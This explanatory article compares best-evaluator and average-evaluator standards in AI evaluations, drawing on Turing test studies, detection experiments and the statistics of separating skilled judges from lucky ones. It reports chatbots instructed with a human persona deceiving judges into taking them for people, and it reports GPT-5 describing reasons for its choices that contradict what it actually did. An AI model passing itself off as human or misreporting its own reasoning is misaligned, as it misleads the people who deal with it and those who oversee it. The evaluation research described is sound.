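# Best-evaluator and average-evaluator thresholds in AI evaluations

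## What does it mean to judge an AI by the best evaluator or by the average one?

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system tests what the system can do or how safely it behaves. Software can score some evaluations against an answer key. Others depend on people, who might talk to the system and guess whether it is a machine, try to make it break its rules, mark its work, or use it for a task they would struggle with alone. An *evaluator* is a person or AI whose judgement or performance decides the result of a test, and the *evaluator pool* is all the evaluators in one test.

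Evaluators differ in skill, sometimes by a lot, so whoever runs a test has to decide whose results count. An *average-evaluator standard* uses the mean or typical result across the pool, while a *best-evaluator standard* uses the results of the most skilled evaluators. The same system can pass under one standard and fail under the other on the same test results.

### What evaluators do

A *discriminator* tries to tell AI output from human output. Examples include a Turing test judge, who has to identify a hidden machine through text conversation, and a teacher who wonders whether a pupil wrote an essay. A *red-teamer* tries to make a system break its rules so that its developer can find faults before release. A *grader* scores the quality or safety of the system's output.

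Some evaluators never pass judgement on the AI. In a persuasion experiment, the *persuader* tries to change an opinion, and the *persuadee* is the person whose opinion the researchers measure. In an *uplift trial*, which measures how much better people do a task with an AI than without it, the evaluator is the user. People who provide a *human baseline* by doing the same task as the AI also count as evaluators, because the AI looks better when they do the task worse.

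What "best" means depends on the evaluator's role. The best discriminator is right most often. In a persuasion experiment, though, the strongest persuader and the most resistant persuadee have opposite effects on the result, and in an uplift trial an expert may achieve the most with the AI while a novice gains more from it. The best grader can be hard to identify because there is often no answer key to check grades against.

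### From many results to one verdict

Suppose twenty judges each read many pairs of texts, one written by a machine and one by a person, and say which is the machine's. Eighteen of them are guessing and are right 50% of the time, while the other two are right 90% of the time. The tester has set a rule that the machine passes if identifications are correct at most 70% of the time. This rule alone doesn't determine whether the machine passes, because there are several ways to combine twenty scores into one number.

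| Way of combining | How it works here | Correct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (18 × 50% + 2 × 90%) ÷ 20 | 54% | Pass |
| Median | Midpoint between the tenth and eleventh judges in order of score | 50% | Pass |
| Majority vote | The answer most judges give on each pair | 64% | Pass |
| Upper percentile (95th) | The nineteenth judge, counting up from the lowest score | 90% | Fail |
| Best individual | The top score | 90% | Fail |
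| Anyone succeeded | At least one judge is right on the pair | Over 99.99% | Fail |

An average can hide a good deal of skill. If the number of judges who are right 90% of the time rises from two to nine in a pool of twenty, and the rest guess, mean accuracy is still only 68%. The machine passes even though nearly half the judges usually catch it. The median stays at 50% until a tenth skilled judge replaces a guesser.

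The majority-vote figure assumes that judges err independently and that a coin flip breaks ties. It is above the mean because the guessers' errors partly cancel while the two skilled judges tend to agree. It is still well below what the tester would get from either skilled judge alone.

An upper percentile gives weight to the best evaluators without relying on a single top score, which may be partly due to luck. In a small pool, however, the result can depend heavily on how the percentile is calculated. The 90th percentile of these twenty scores falls exactly on the boundary between the guessers and the skilled evaluators, and common ways of calculating it give answers from 50% to 86%.

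The "anyone succeeded" rule is useless for a two-way guess, because twenty people tossing coins would all be wrong on only about one pair in a million. The rule makes more sense where luck rarely produces a success and a single success does harm, as when a red-teamer extracts something dangerous. If 200 red-teamers each have an independent 1% chance of breaking a system, the mean success rate is 1%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. The rule is usually paired with the best-evaluator standard, but a large enough group of mediocre evaluators can meet it without a skilled one.

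### Turing's average interrogator

The 70% in the example comes from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced the Turing test. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play this "imitation game" so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning.

That was a prediction, though later writers often treat it as the pass mark. Turing's actual criterion was relative. In his game, a man pretends to be a woman, and an interrogator has to say which of two hidden players is which. A machine then replaces the man, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Comparing two error rates only makes sense over many games, and Turing did suggest using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right.

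Turing returned to the subject in a BBC radio discussion that first aired on 14 January 1952, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He said the machine had to fool "a considerable proportion of a jury", whose members "should not be expert about machines". The share of judges fooled is another pool statistic. If each of the twenty judges above gave a single verdict, the machine would fool about nine of them on average, which most people would call a considerable proportion.

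Bernardo Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, gives two reasons for keeping experts off the jury. First, Turing expected them to be biased against the machine. He wrote in a 1948 report that we feel "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict, so a person who knows how the machine works may deny that it is intelligent however well it performs. Second, a jury of ordinary people ties passing the test to a change in public perception, which experts might be too close to notice.

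The argument about bias is weaker than it looks when the test has a right answer. If exactly one of two hidden players is a machine, an expert determined to see machines everywhere still has to choose between them, and prejudice alone won't make the choice correct. For the jury version, Turing proposed that the jury sometimes face a real man, so that it could not say "It must be a machine" every time without thinking. An expert who is right 90% of the time under such rules has noticed a difference between the machine and the human. The argument about public perception still holds, but it concerns the purpose of the test.

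Diane Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, defends a more radical view of the judge. On Proudfoot's interpretation, Turing held that intelligence depends partly on how we respond to a thing, so there is no observer-independent fact for a sharper judge to detect. The evidence is again the 1948 report, where Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and described an early version of the game. A "rather poor" chess player faces either another poor player or a person working through a chess program with pencil and paper, and may find it hard to tell which. Anyone who accepts this account has little use for a best-evaluator standard. The account does not carry over to whether a machine wrote a particular text, because the answer to that doesn't depend on how anyone responds to the text.

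### Who or what is average?

Readers disagree about what "average" describes in Turing's phrase "an average interrogator". Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's papers, takes it to describe each judge, who is presumably not a computer scientist, a psychologist or anyone else whose training makes them better at the task than most people. Alexandre Kabbach, in *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), quotes Copeland but prefers to apply the word to the pooled jury. Because Turing used the singular but wanted statistics from several interrogators, Kabbach considers the average interrogator a mathematical abstraction, the mean of many people's judgements. This method assumes that individual variation is error around a true value and that averaging recovers the value. Kabbach traces that assumption back to nineteenth-century statistics, and before that to astronomy.

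Kabbach notes that the two readings are compatible, since a tester can average over a pool of non-experts. But if the two good judges in the example are good because of training, Copeland's reading excludes them and the mean falls to 50%, while Kabbach's includes them and the mean is 54%. Under both readings, the machine passes and the two judges don't decide the result.

Treating variation between judges as error is a problem for anyone who cares about that 90%. The assumption is fair when judges differ because of their mood or the questions they happened to ask, but not when two of them have found a real giveaway and would find it again.

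An average also depends on the population it is taken from. Turing did not specify one beyond his rule about experts, and Kabbach warns that psychologists' habit of recruiting from rich Western societies could make "normal" mean normal in those societies. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), which cites the 1952 remark, drew its participants from a single university's community. They may satisfy the rule about experts, but they are not a cross-section of the public.

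### Judges for a prize and for a bet

The Loebner Prize, an annual competition for conversational programs, began at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Stuart Shieber, a referee at the event, writes in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the prize committee wanted judges with "no special expertise in computer science". It recruited ten through a newspaper job advertisement that asked for little beyond typing ability, followed by an interview.

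Each judge ranked eight hidden parties, six programs and two humans, from least to most human, and marked where in the ranking they thought the machines ended and the people began. The program with the best average rank won the prize, though both humans ranked higher on average than all six programs. Judges still mistook a program for a human in 8 of 60 cases. Five of those eight involved Joseph Weintraub's program, so it fooled half the judges, as a newspaper headline reported. Shieber adds that computer experts could readily tell the programs from the people. Many of the programs relied on the tricks of ELIZA, a 1960s program that repeated users' own words back to them.

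A result of five out of ten judges is weak evidence even for an average-evaluator standard, because it is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* similarly criticizes this contest and two later ones for running trials too small to show how an average interrogator would do.

Expertise does not guarantee skill at evaluating AI. Shieber recalls a 1972 experiment in which psychiatrists read transcripts of conversations with paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program that simulated one. The psychiatrists, who were trained to assess patients rather than detect programs, did no better than chance at picking out the program. One explanation is that psychiatrists expect evasive and disconnected answers from a paranoid patient.

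In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three humans for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans. The rules set no level of expertise for the judges. They are chosen by a committee made up of Kurzweil and Kapor (or their delegates) and a third person whom those two choose.

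As written, this is closer to an average-evaluator rule, because one sharp judge cannot block a pass. But the difficulty of the test depends on which judges the committee chooses as well as how it counts their votes. If each judge independently had an even chance of taking the computer for a human, the computer would convince at least two of the three half the time. If each had a 10% chance, it would do so about 3% of the time. A committee that appointed three experts would in effect have set a best-evaluator test, whatever the voting rule.

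### Skill and working conditions

A judge's score also depends on what the organisers allow. At the first Loebner contest, they planned about fifteen minutes for each conversation but cut this to about seven after equipment failures. Judges had to keep to one topic per program and could not use "trickery or guile". Shieber later asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub's first idea was to type gibberish and see whether it came back later, and his next was to repeat a question several times. The rules forbade both. Adding Weintraub to the judges would have made the panel more skilled, but under these rules it might not have caught more programs.

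The bettors of 2002 chose longer interviews, at two hours each, but barred the judges from using machine intelligence for help. Turing's forecasts depended on the test conditions. His fifty-year forecast assumed five minutes of questioning and a 70% success rate for the interrogator. In the 1952 broadcast, IEEE Spectrum recounts, Turing thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred.

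Incentives are easier to overlook. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) points out that Turing did not say how to motivate the participants. A bored volunteer may score differently from an equally able judge who is paid for each correct answer.

Some apparent skill can also be taught quickly. A judge who has never heard of ELIZA can learn in a minute to test a program with gibberish, which may greatly narrow the gap with an expert, at least against programs of that kind. A score of 54% for the average judge is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the time limit, the permitted tools, the pay, and what the organisers told the judges beforehand.

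## What does it show when people cannot tell a machine from a human?

When a pool of judges scores close to 50%, the texts may contain no clues about who produced them, or the judges may have missed the clues. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case a *failure of encoding*, in which machine and human output overlap so closely that a text carries no information about its source. It calls the second a *failure of readout*, in which the text carries that information but the judge does not extract it. Only a failure of encoding is a fact about the machine (and about the people whose writing the tester compares it with), because a failure of readout depends on the judges, and other judges might not share it.

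### The best possible judge

Suppose a judge sees one text, which is equally likely to come from a person or from the machine. Each source has some probability of producing each possible text. The judge can do no better than name whichever source is more likely to produce the text in front of them, and their accuracy is then

1/2 + TV/2

where TV is the *total variation distance* between the two sources. To calculate it, take the difference between the two probabilities for every possible text, ignore the signs, add up the differences and halve the sum. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

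Each source is equally likely to be used, so the probability that a particular text turns up and the judge identifies its source correctly is half the larger of the text's probabilities under the two sources. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the difference between them. Over all texts, the averages sum to 1 and the half-differences sum to TV, and halving the total gives the formula.

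If the sources differ only in typing errors, which occur in 30% of human texts and 10% of machine texts, the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.2, and no judge can exceed 60% accuracy. A judge reaches 60% by labeling texts with errors human and the rest machine-written, which is right for 30% of the human texts and 90% of the machine texts. With twenty independent texts from the same source, a judge can count how many contain errors, and the ceiling rises to 88%. More text never lowers the ceiling, but judges may not get near it.

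One judge who is right 90% of the time in the long run is therefore enough to refute a claim that the machine is indistinguishable from a human, because that accuracy shows that TV is at least 0.8. A thousand judges who all score 50% do not prove the claim, because they may all miss the same difference. For example, if only the machine typed two spaces after every full stop and the screen showed them as one, human readers would all be guessing, but a two-line program that read the raw text would always be right.

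A judge who is right only 10% of the time refutes the claim that people cannot tell a machine from a human just as well as one who is right 90% of the time, because anyone could reverse the first judge's answers and be right 90% of the time. This matters in practice because in some of the best-known "passes", judges were right well under 50% of the time.

In a live conversation, what the machine writes depends on what the judge asks, so each line of questioning has its own total variation distance (TV) between the machine's replies and a human's. Joseph Weintraub's idea of typing gibberish at his own program would have produced a difference that small talk might not have. Judges who never ask a revealing question get no replies that would help them tell the machine from a human.

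### The same texts with different readers

Zhao and colleagues removed that complication by using fixed texts. They took short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding from the Strange Stories psychological test, and collected explanations of the characters' behaviour from people and from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. They kept only correct explanations, so that judges could not spot the machine by its mistakes. They did not tell the models to imitate a person.

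Each of 3,824 people then read one story and a pair of explanations, one human and one AI. Some had to pick out the AI's explanation and others the human's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged the pairs. The researchers measured *sensitivity* (d′), or how well a judge separates the two sources, apart from any bias towards one answer. A d′ of zero means the judge performed at chance.

| Judges | Texts | Find the AI's: d′ | Correct | Find the human's: d′ | Correct |
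|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Human and GPT-4 | 1.36 | 75% | 1.10 | 71% |
| People | Human and GPT-5 | 0.77 | 65% | 0.27 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | Human and GPT-5 | 2.09 | 85% | 2.01 | 84% |

The percentages are converted from d′, and the conversion depends on a convention. In a two-choice task, textbooks often divide d′ by √2 to make it comparable with tests on single texts. Zhao and colleagues did not, so the share of correct answers for an unbiased judge is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. GPT-5's percentages are probably too low, because d′ for each pair was calculated from only eight judgements per task and the correction for extreme scores caps d′ at about 2.56, or 90% correct.

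People did about ten points better on GPT-5 pairs when they looked for the AI's text than when they looked for the human's. The pairs were the same in both cases, and identifying one text also identifies the other, so the texts themselves can't explain the gap. At least that part of people's poor performance therefore comes from failing to use information the texts contain.

To estimate how much information the texts carried, the researchers fitted a simple statistical classifier to twelve features, such as length, typing errors, punctuation and redundancy. It identified the sources in 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs, so GPT-5's writing was only slightly closer to people's. The paper does not say whether the researchers tested the classifier on pairs they had not used to fit it. If they did not, the use of twelve features on 120 pairs could have inflated the score. The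 conclusion does not depend on that score, though, because GPT-5 got about 85% right without any fitting.

Human judges seem to have looked for the wrong things. GPT-4's explanations were longer than people's, and judges used length as a clue. GPT-5's were not longer, but judges still relied heavily on length and made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which now distinguished the sources better. GPT-4 made a worse mistake as a judge. When asked to find the human's text, it favoured the longer one and was right only about 30% of the time.

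GPT-5 was the best judge in the experiment, but it reported treating detail and readability as signs of AI when its choices followed the opposite rule. People's explanations matched their choices better. An excellent judge's explanations might therefore be of little use for training other judges.

The experiment cannot show how skill varies between people, because each person judged only one pair. An overall accuracy of 65% might mean that everyone does slightly better than chance, or that 30% of people can always tell and the rest guess.

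### When judges prefer the machine

The most famous recent pass comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Judges chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine for five minutes, then said which was the person. The judges were undergraduates and paid online participants with no special training. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives the overall results. When the models were instructed to play a young, introverted person who used slang and knew internet culture, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without those instructions, the rates fell to 36% and 38%. Judges chose ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

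GPT-4.5 easily passed the average-evaluator standard, with judges taking it for the human 73% of the time. If its conversations were indistinguishable from a person's, judges would have been right about half the time. They were right only 27% of the time, so anyone who reversed their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 therefore differed consistently from the people, and judges mostly took the difference as a sign that it was the human.

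Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that if judges score below 50%, the experimenters did something wrong, since a machine should not be able to seem more human than a person. They also point out that judges in the three-party test often failed to catch even ELIZA, which suggests careless judging. If attentive judges always spot ELIZA and the rest toss a coin, ELIZA's 23% success rate implies that almost half the verdicts were coin tosses. But coin tosses pull judges' scores towards 50%, so they can't explain a score of 27%, whereas a mistaken idea of how people write can. Bergen himself says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", which fits the machine matching the judges' idea of a person better than real people did.

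*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an earlier, simpler experiment in which each judge talked for five minutes to a single partner, either a person or a machine. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, which is not significantly different from 50%. But they called real people human 67% of the time, significantly more often than GPT-4. Averaged over the two kinds of partner, judges were right just over 56% of the time, so as a group they did distinguish GPT-4 from humans, though weakly. When judges talk to one partner at a time, calling the machine human 50% of the time indicates chance performance only if they also call real people human half the time.

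The clearest evidence that the conversations contained information that could distinguish a machine from a human comes from the three-party transcripts. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of these transcripts and asked them to identify the conversation in each pair that involved only humans.

| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text | 89.4% |
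| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| The original human judges | 54.6% |
| DetectGPT, an open-source detector | 46.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 44.9% |

GPTZero's results show that the transcripts contained a lot of evidence about which participant was the machine, though a tester with only DetectGPT and Claude Haiku 4.5 might well have concluded that they contained none. GPTZero was also at a disadvantage, since it could not ask its own questions and had only the answers the human judges had drawn out. The judges, however, had to hold two conversations at once under a time limit.

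Hager and colleagues caution that the strongest language-model judges are newer than the models they judged, and may have been trained on those models' output. The judges' advantage might be smaller against models of their own generation. The claim that GPT-4.5 is indistinguishable from a human still fails, because it doesn't matter how a judge learned to tell the two apart.

The best judge also changed with the machine. The persona cut Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 95.8% to 59.0% and people's from 68.5% to 39.9%, but left GPTZero about as accurate as before. Against ELIZA, GPTZero was only 59% accurate, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right every time. GPTZero looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, and ELIZA is not a language model. Applying a best-evaluator standard to several machines may therefore require more than one evaluator.

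The lay result still matters to someone who wants to know whether strangers online will take a chatbot for a person. Ordinary readers' failure to detect the machine answers that question, regardless of what GPTZero could have detected. Jones and Bergen suggest that their 2024 result, if anything, underestimates the potential for deception, because the judges knew that their partner might be a machine, while people outside experiments are often not considering that possibility.

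### Conditions or people?

Other three-party tests with ordinary judges have produced very different scores. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, 36 of 37 judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The researchers excluded students and staff in computer science and philosophy, so the judges were not an expert panel. Judges rehearsed beforehand, played one game each in a controlled room and took as long as they liked, typically about twelve minutes. For comparison, the researchers also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, and judges were right in 16 of 37 games. GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed Turing's criterion, which is to fool judges as often as the man does, and also fooled them less often than chance.

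The table puts this beside other three-party results. Chance is 50% in every row.

| Test | Machine | Time limit | Judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, persona | 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 minutes | 64% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona | 5 minutes | 44% |
| Jones and Bergen, replication | LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona | 15 minutes | 44% |
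| Jones and Bergen, replication | GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| *A Rigorous Turing Test* | GPT-4-Turbo | None | 97% |

The paper reporting the 97% result suggests that machines may have passed elsewhere because of short time limits. The evidence for this is thin. LLaMA-3.1-405B is the only model in the table tested at both five and fifteen minutes, and the extra time made no difference. GPT-5 did worse at fifteen minutes than GPT-4.5 had at five, but OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so both the model and the time limit changed. In the New Zealand test, judges were not more accurate in longer games, and the few who finished within five minutes were all correct. However, there was only one error in 37 games, so the test could reveal little about whether game length affects accuracy.

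The machine and its instructions look like a better explanation. GPT-4-Turbo had instructions to use formal language and reply in up to two sentences, whereas Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. Removing the persona from GPT-4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 27% to 64%, while the time limit and the way the researchers recruited judges stayed the same. Comparisons of time limits have all produced smaller shifts.

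Differences between the judges are harder to rule out. In the New Zealand test, the judge and the human contestant belonged to the same university and could test each other on things an outsider wouldn't know. The UC San Diego paper suggests that such "common ground" might explain why its undergraduates did slightly better than online participants. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, undergraduates were right in 31% of 107 games and online participants in 24% of 147, but a gap that small could easily be due to luck.

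Rahimov and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of conditions by testing Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model by current standards, in two settings with judges from the same online labour market. In the simple setting, judges chatted with one partner for two minutes and received a flat fee. In the enhanced setting, they had five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, had to pass a short quiz on the instructions and could double their pay by answering correctly.

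Without a persona, judges' accuracy rose from 68% (28 of 41) in the simple setting to 93% (27 of 29) in the enhanced one. With a persona, it rose from 44% (18 of 41) to 71% (22 of 31). These gains are large, but they cannot be attributed to any one change because all the changes were made together. The quiz also screened out inattentive people, so the gains are partly due to a difference in who the judges were.

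The scores from the two settings also can't be compared directly, because the partner in the simple setting was always a machine, although the judges didn't know this. A judge who answered "machine" every time would have scored 100% without detecting anything, so the simple setting measured how suspicious judges were. The enhanced setting made judges choose between a person and a machine. Even with a human for comparison, more time and a bonus, 9 of 31 judges mistook a very small model with a persona for the person.

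### What judges bring with them

If readout matters so much, people who know more about AI might be better at telling machines from humans. The first evidence suggested that they were. Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online test and analysed 4,730 games in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* Accuracy rose with judges' self-reported knowledge of language models and with the number of games they had played.

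Neither finding has held up well. Before the 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen predicted that knowledgeable judges would do better, but they did not. Hager and colleagues report that accuracy in the three-party test had no consistent relationship with either knowledge of language models or frequency of chatbot use. Rahimov and colleagues note that judges in that test got worse over their eight rounds. One possible reason is that a judge who catches one machine expects the next to behave the same way, and is then fooled by a different model.

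The 2023 volunteers came through social media, and many may have been enthusiasts who differed from paid participants in more than knowledge. They also faced many weak prompts, which practice might help judges detect. The strongest prompt did about equally well in judges' first games (51%) and overall (50%), but most of its games were first games, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether practice would have helped against it.

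In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, frequent chatbot users were better at finding GPT-5's text, and relied on punctuation and typing errors instead of the outdated clue of length. They were no better when asked to find the human's text. Frequent use may keep people's clues up to date, but the advantage is not yet a robust skill, because it disappeared when the researchers reworded the question.

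Another kind of expertise is knowing the people the machine imitates. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected it to be decisive in Finland. Finnish is scarce in training data, everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from formal written Finnish, and even second-generation Finnish Somalis had struggled to pass as majority Finns in earlier imitation games. They registered a prediction that judges would spot ChatGPT 5.2 more often than chance. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

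The judges' written reasons show that colloquial Finnish misled them. Sixteen judges treated it as a sign of a human, in 23 rounds of questions and answers, and were right in 2 rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. The opposite assumption would have been right in 15 of the 17 decided rounds. In earlier games between humans, language had been the most reliable way to expose an impostor. The Finnish judges knew their language well but had an outdated idea of what a machine could do with it. Questions that probed the known limits of language models worked better, though judges asked few of them.

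The Finnish test also shows how easy it is for a machine to pass when passing means that researchers find no significant difference from chance. Of the 33 judges who made a decision, 17 were correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 67%. A smaller study would have been even easier to pass. Jones and Bergen addressed this problem in 2024 by including ELIZA. Judges could tell that ELIZA was a machine, so their failure to do the same with GPT-4 was at least not because the test couldn't detect any machine. The Finnish researchers tested only one machine, and they had it match the length of the human's answer, which removed a possible giveaway.

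Results were also unclear when judges knew the person well. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Personal Imitation Game in which the judge has to recognise a particular friend. In groups of three people who knew each other well, judges told the real friend from a human impersonator in 17 of 30 rounds. The researchers then built an AI imitation of their lead author from ten years of private messages. Friends and colleagues chose the author over the AI in 13 of 20 rounds. When the AI was paired with a human friend imitating him, they chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. None of these rates differs reliably from chance.

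The rules made for better conversation but limited how much judges could use what they knew about their friends. Everyone had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and the researchers banned questions like what the judge had given the friend for a birthday. Wellyanto and colleagues cite another project, the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from someone they knew. Imitations that did well with strangers failed with acquaintances, so personal knowledge can matter a great deal when the task lets judges use it.

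Some judges may be better than others even though these studies found no correlation with background. Most of the studies asked people to rate their own knowledge, and people who think they understand chatbots may not be the ones who can spot them. In the 2024 experiment, each judge played only one game and so scored either 0% or 100%. A few excellent judges could have taken part without anyone being able to identify them.

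## How can a skilled evaluator be told from a lucky one?

Skill is easier to see when each judge completes many trials instead of one. But a tester who picks the highest scorer will usually overrate that person, because top scorers tend to have been lucky as well as skilled.

### The best of a hundred guessers

Suppose 100 judges each see 20 pairs of texts and try to pick the machine's text in each pair, but all of them are guessing. Any one judge has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 88%. The top score averages 15.5 out of 20, or 77%. Under the 70% rule used earlier, the machine would usually fail a best-individual test even though nobody could detect it. With 200 pairs per judge, the top score would average only 59%.

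The same effect applies to skilled judges. A judge's score is their long-run accuracy plus luck, such as which texts they saw. Selecting the highest scorers also selects for good luck, which averages out to zero on fresh trials. Their scores then fall back towards the pool's average, which is called *regression to the mean*. The lowest scorers improve for the same reason, so a training course for the ten worst judges would seem to work even if it had no effect.

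Statisticians call the inflation of the top score the *winner's curse*. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) points out that this inflation also invalidates the usual margins of error, which assume that the result was not chosen for being high.

### Separating skill from luck

The simplest method is to select judges on one set of trials and test them on another. A guesser who got 15 out of 20 in the first set will get 10 in the second on average, and has only a 2% chance of scoring 15 or more again. The second set must play no part in the selection. If the tester retests five guessers and reports only the best result, the chance that it is 15 or more rises to about 10%. The second set should also use new texts, because a judge who happened to recognise a text the first time will recognise it again.

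Another approach is to recruit people by a trait fixed in advance, such as their training or their score on an earlier test. Their average is then free of the winner's curse, because nobody chose them for their results on this task. But the trait may have little to do with the skill. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) distinguish expertise, which appears on a résumé, from skill, which they define as consistently strong performance relative to others. They review forecasting research and roughly rank the predictors of skill, with past accuracy at the top and expertise at the bottom.

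A tester who has only one set of scores can correct for the number of people compared. To keep the chance that any of 100 guessers passes below 5%, the tester divides 5% by 100 and accepts only scores that a single guesser would reach less than 0.05% of the time. With 20 trials, that means at least 18 correct, or 90%. This rule guards against lucky guessers but rejects many skilled judges. A judge whose true accuracy is 75% would pass only 9% of the time. With 100 trials, the required score drops to 67%, and the same judge would pass about 97% of the time.

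Clearing the bar shows that a judge is not guessing, but the score still overestimates the judge's accuracy. Zrnic and Fithian's correction gives valid margins of error for the winner, even when the candidates' results are correlated, as they are when all the judges read the same texts. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add some randomness to the selection. Their method picks almost as well as taking the top scorers and gives narrower margins of error than existing methods.

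The tester also has to decide whether to estimate the accuracy of the judge who came top or that of the best judge in the pool, who may have scored lower by chance. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomised experiments, shows that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective.

### Shrinking scores towards the average

In *empirical Bayes* estimation, the whole pool's results determine how much to trust each score. Suppose 100 judges complete 20 trials each, and their scores have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, for a variance of 169.

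Luck alone would produce a variance of about 60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120. The remaining 49 of the total 169 is the variance in true accuracy, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 7 points. Real differences account for 49 ÷ 169, or 29%, of the variation, so the tester estimates each judge's true accuracy by keeping 29% of their distance from the mean. A judge who got 18 out of 20 right is 30 points above the mean, so the estimate is 60 + 0.29 × 30, or about 69%. With 200 trials per judge, the variance due to luck would fall to 12 and the tester would keep 80% of the distance, so a score of 80% would give an estimate of 76%.

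This calculation works well if true accuracy follows a bell curve, but it can badly underrate experts who are far more accurate than everyone else. In the earlier pool of eighteen guessers and two judges who are right 90% of the time, it would estimate the accuracy of someone who scored 18 out of 20 at about 74%. A guesser almost never gets 18 right, so a tester who knew the pool contained those two types would conclude that the scorer was almost certainly an expert, with an accuracy close to 90%. Plotting the scores before shrinking them is useful because it can show whether they form one group or two.

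Judges who see different texts are also hard to compare, because some will get easier texts. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe *item-response models*, which are also used in school testing. These models estimate each question's difficulty and each person's skill together, and give more weight to questions that separate strong performers from weak ones.

### Skill that lasts from year to year

Forecasting provides some of the best evidence that skill at judgement can persist. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a US intelligence forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015, recruited thousands of volunteers to put probabilities on world events. It labelled the most accurate 2% *superforecasters*. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70% of them kept that status the following year, compared with the roughly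 2% expected if the ranking had been pure luck.

AI Impacts also reports a correlation of 0.65 between one year's performance and the next across all forecasters. That is high, but it implies substantial regression to the mean. If scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would mean that only about 27% of the top 2% stayed there the next year, not 70%.

The difference may be partly due to how the project treated its top performers. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the organisers put them into elite teams each year, and that they then avoided the expected regression two years in a row. Teamwork improves forecasts, so the second-year results reflected both the superforecasters' original skill and the help they received. The 70% figure is good evidence that the project could assemble a group that stayed excellent,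 but weaker evidence of how well the same individuals would have done alone.

### People who are exceptionally good with faces

*Super-recognisers* are people who are exceptionally good at recognising human faces. Researchers can identify them with standard face tests before showing them any AI images, so they are a good example of evaluators selected by a trait fixed in advance.

*Too good to be true* compared how well 36 super-recognisers and other people could tell AI-made faces from photographs. The super-recognisers did 15% better than a typical sample and 7% better than 89 motivated volunteers. The gap from the volunteers was 0.55 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen super-recogniser would beat a randomly chosen volunteer about 65% of the time. Gilbert (2026) reports in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* that some ordinary participants outperformed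 super-recognisers.

*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used a newer image generator, StyleGAN3. Its super-recognisers had scored at least two standard deviations above average on three or more earlier face tests. Some participants judged one face at a time, and others picked the AI face from a pair. Separate groups did each task after about five minutes of training, which covered typical flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and included feedback on ten practice faces.

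| Group | One face, untrained: d′ | One face, trained: d′ | Pairs, untrained: correct | Pairs, trained: correct |
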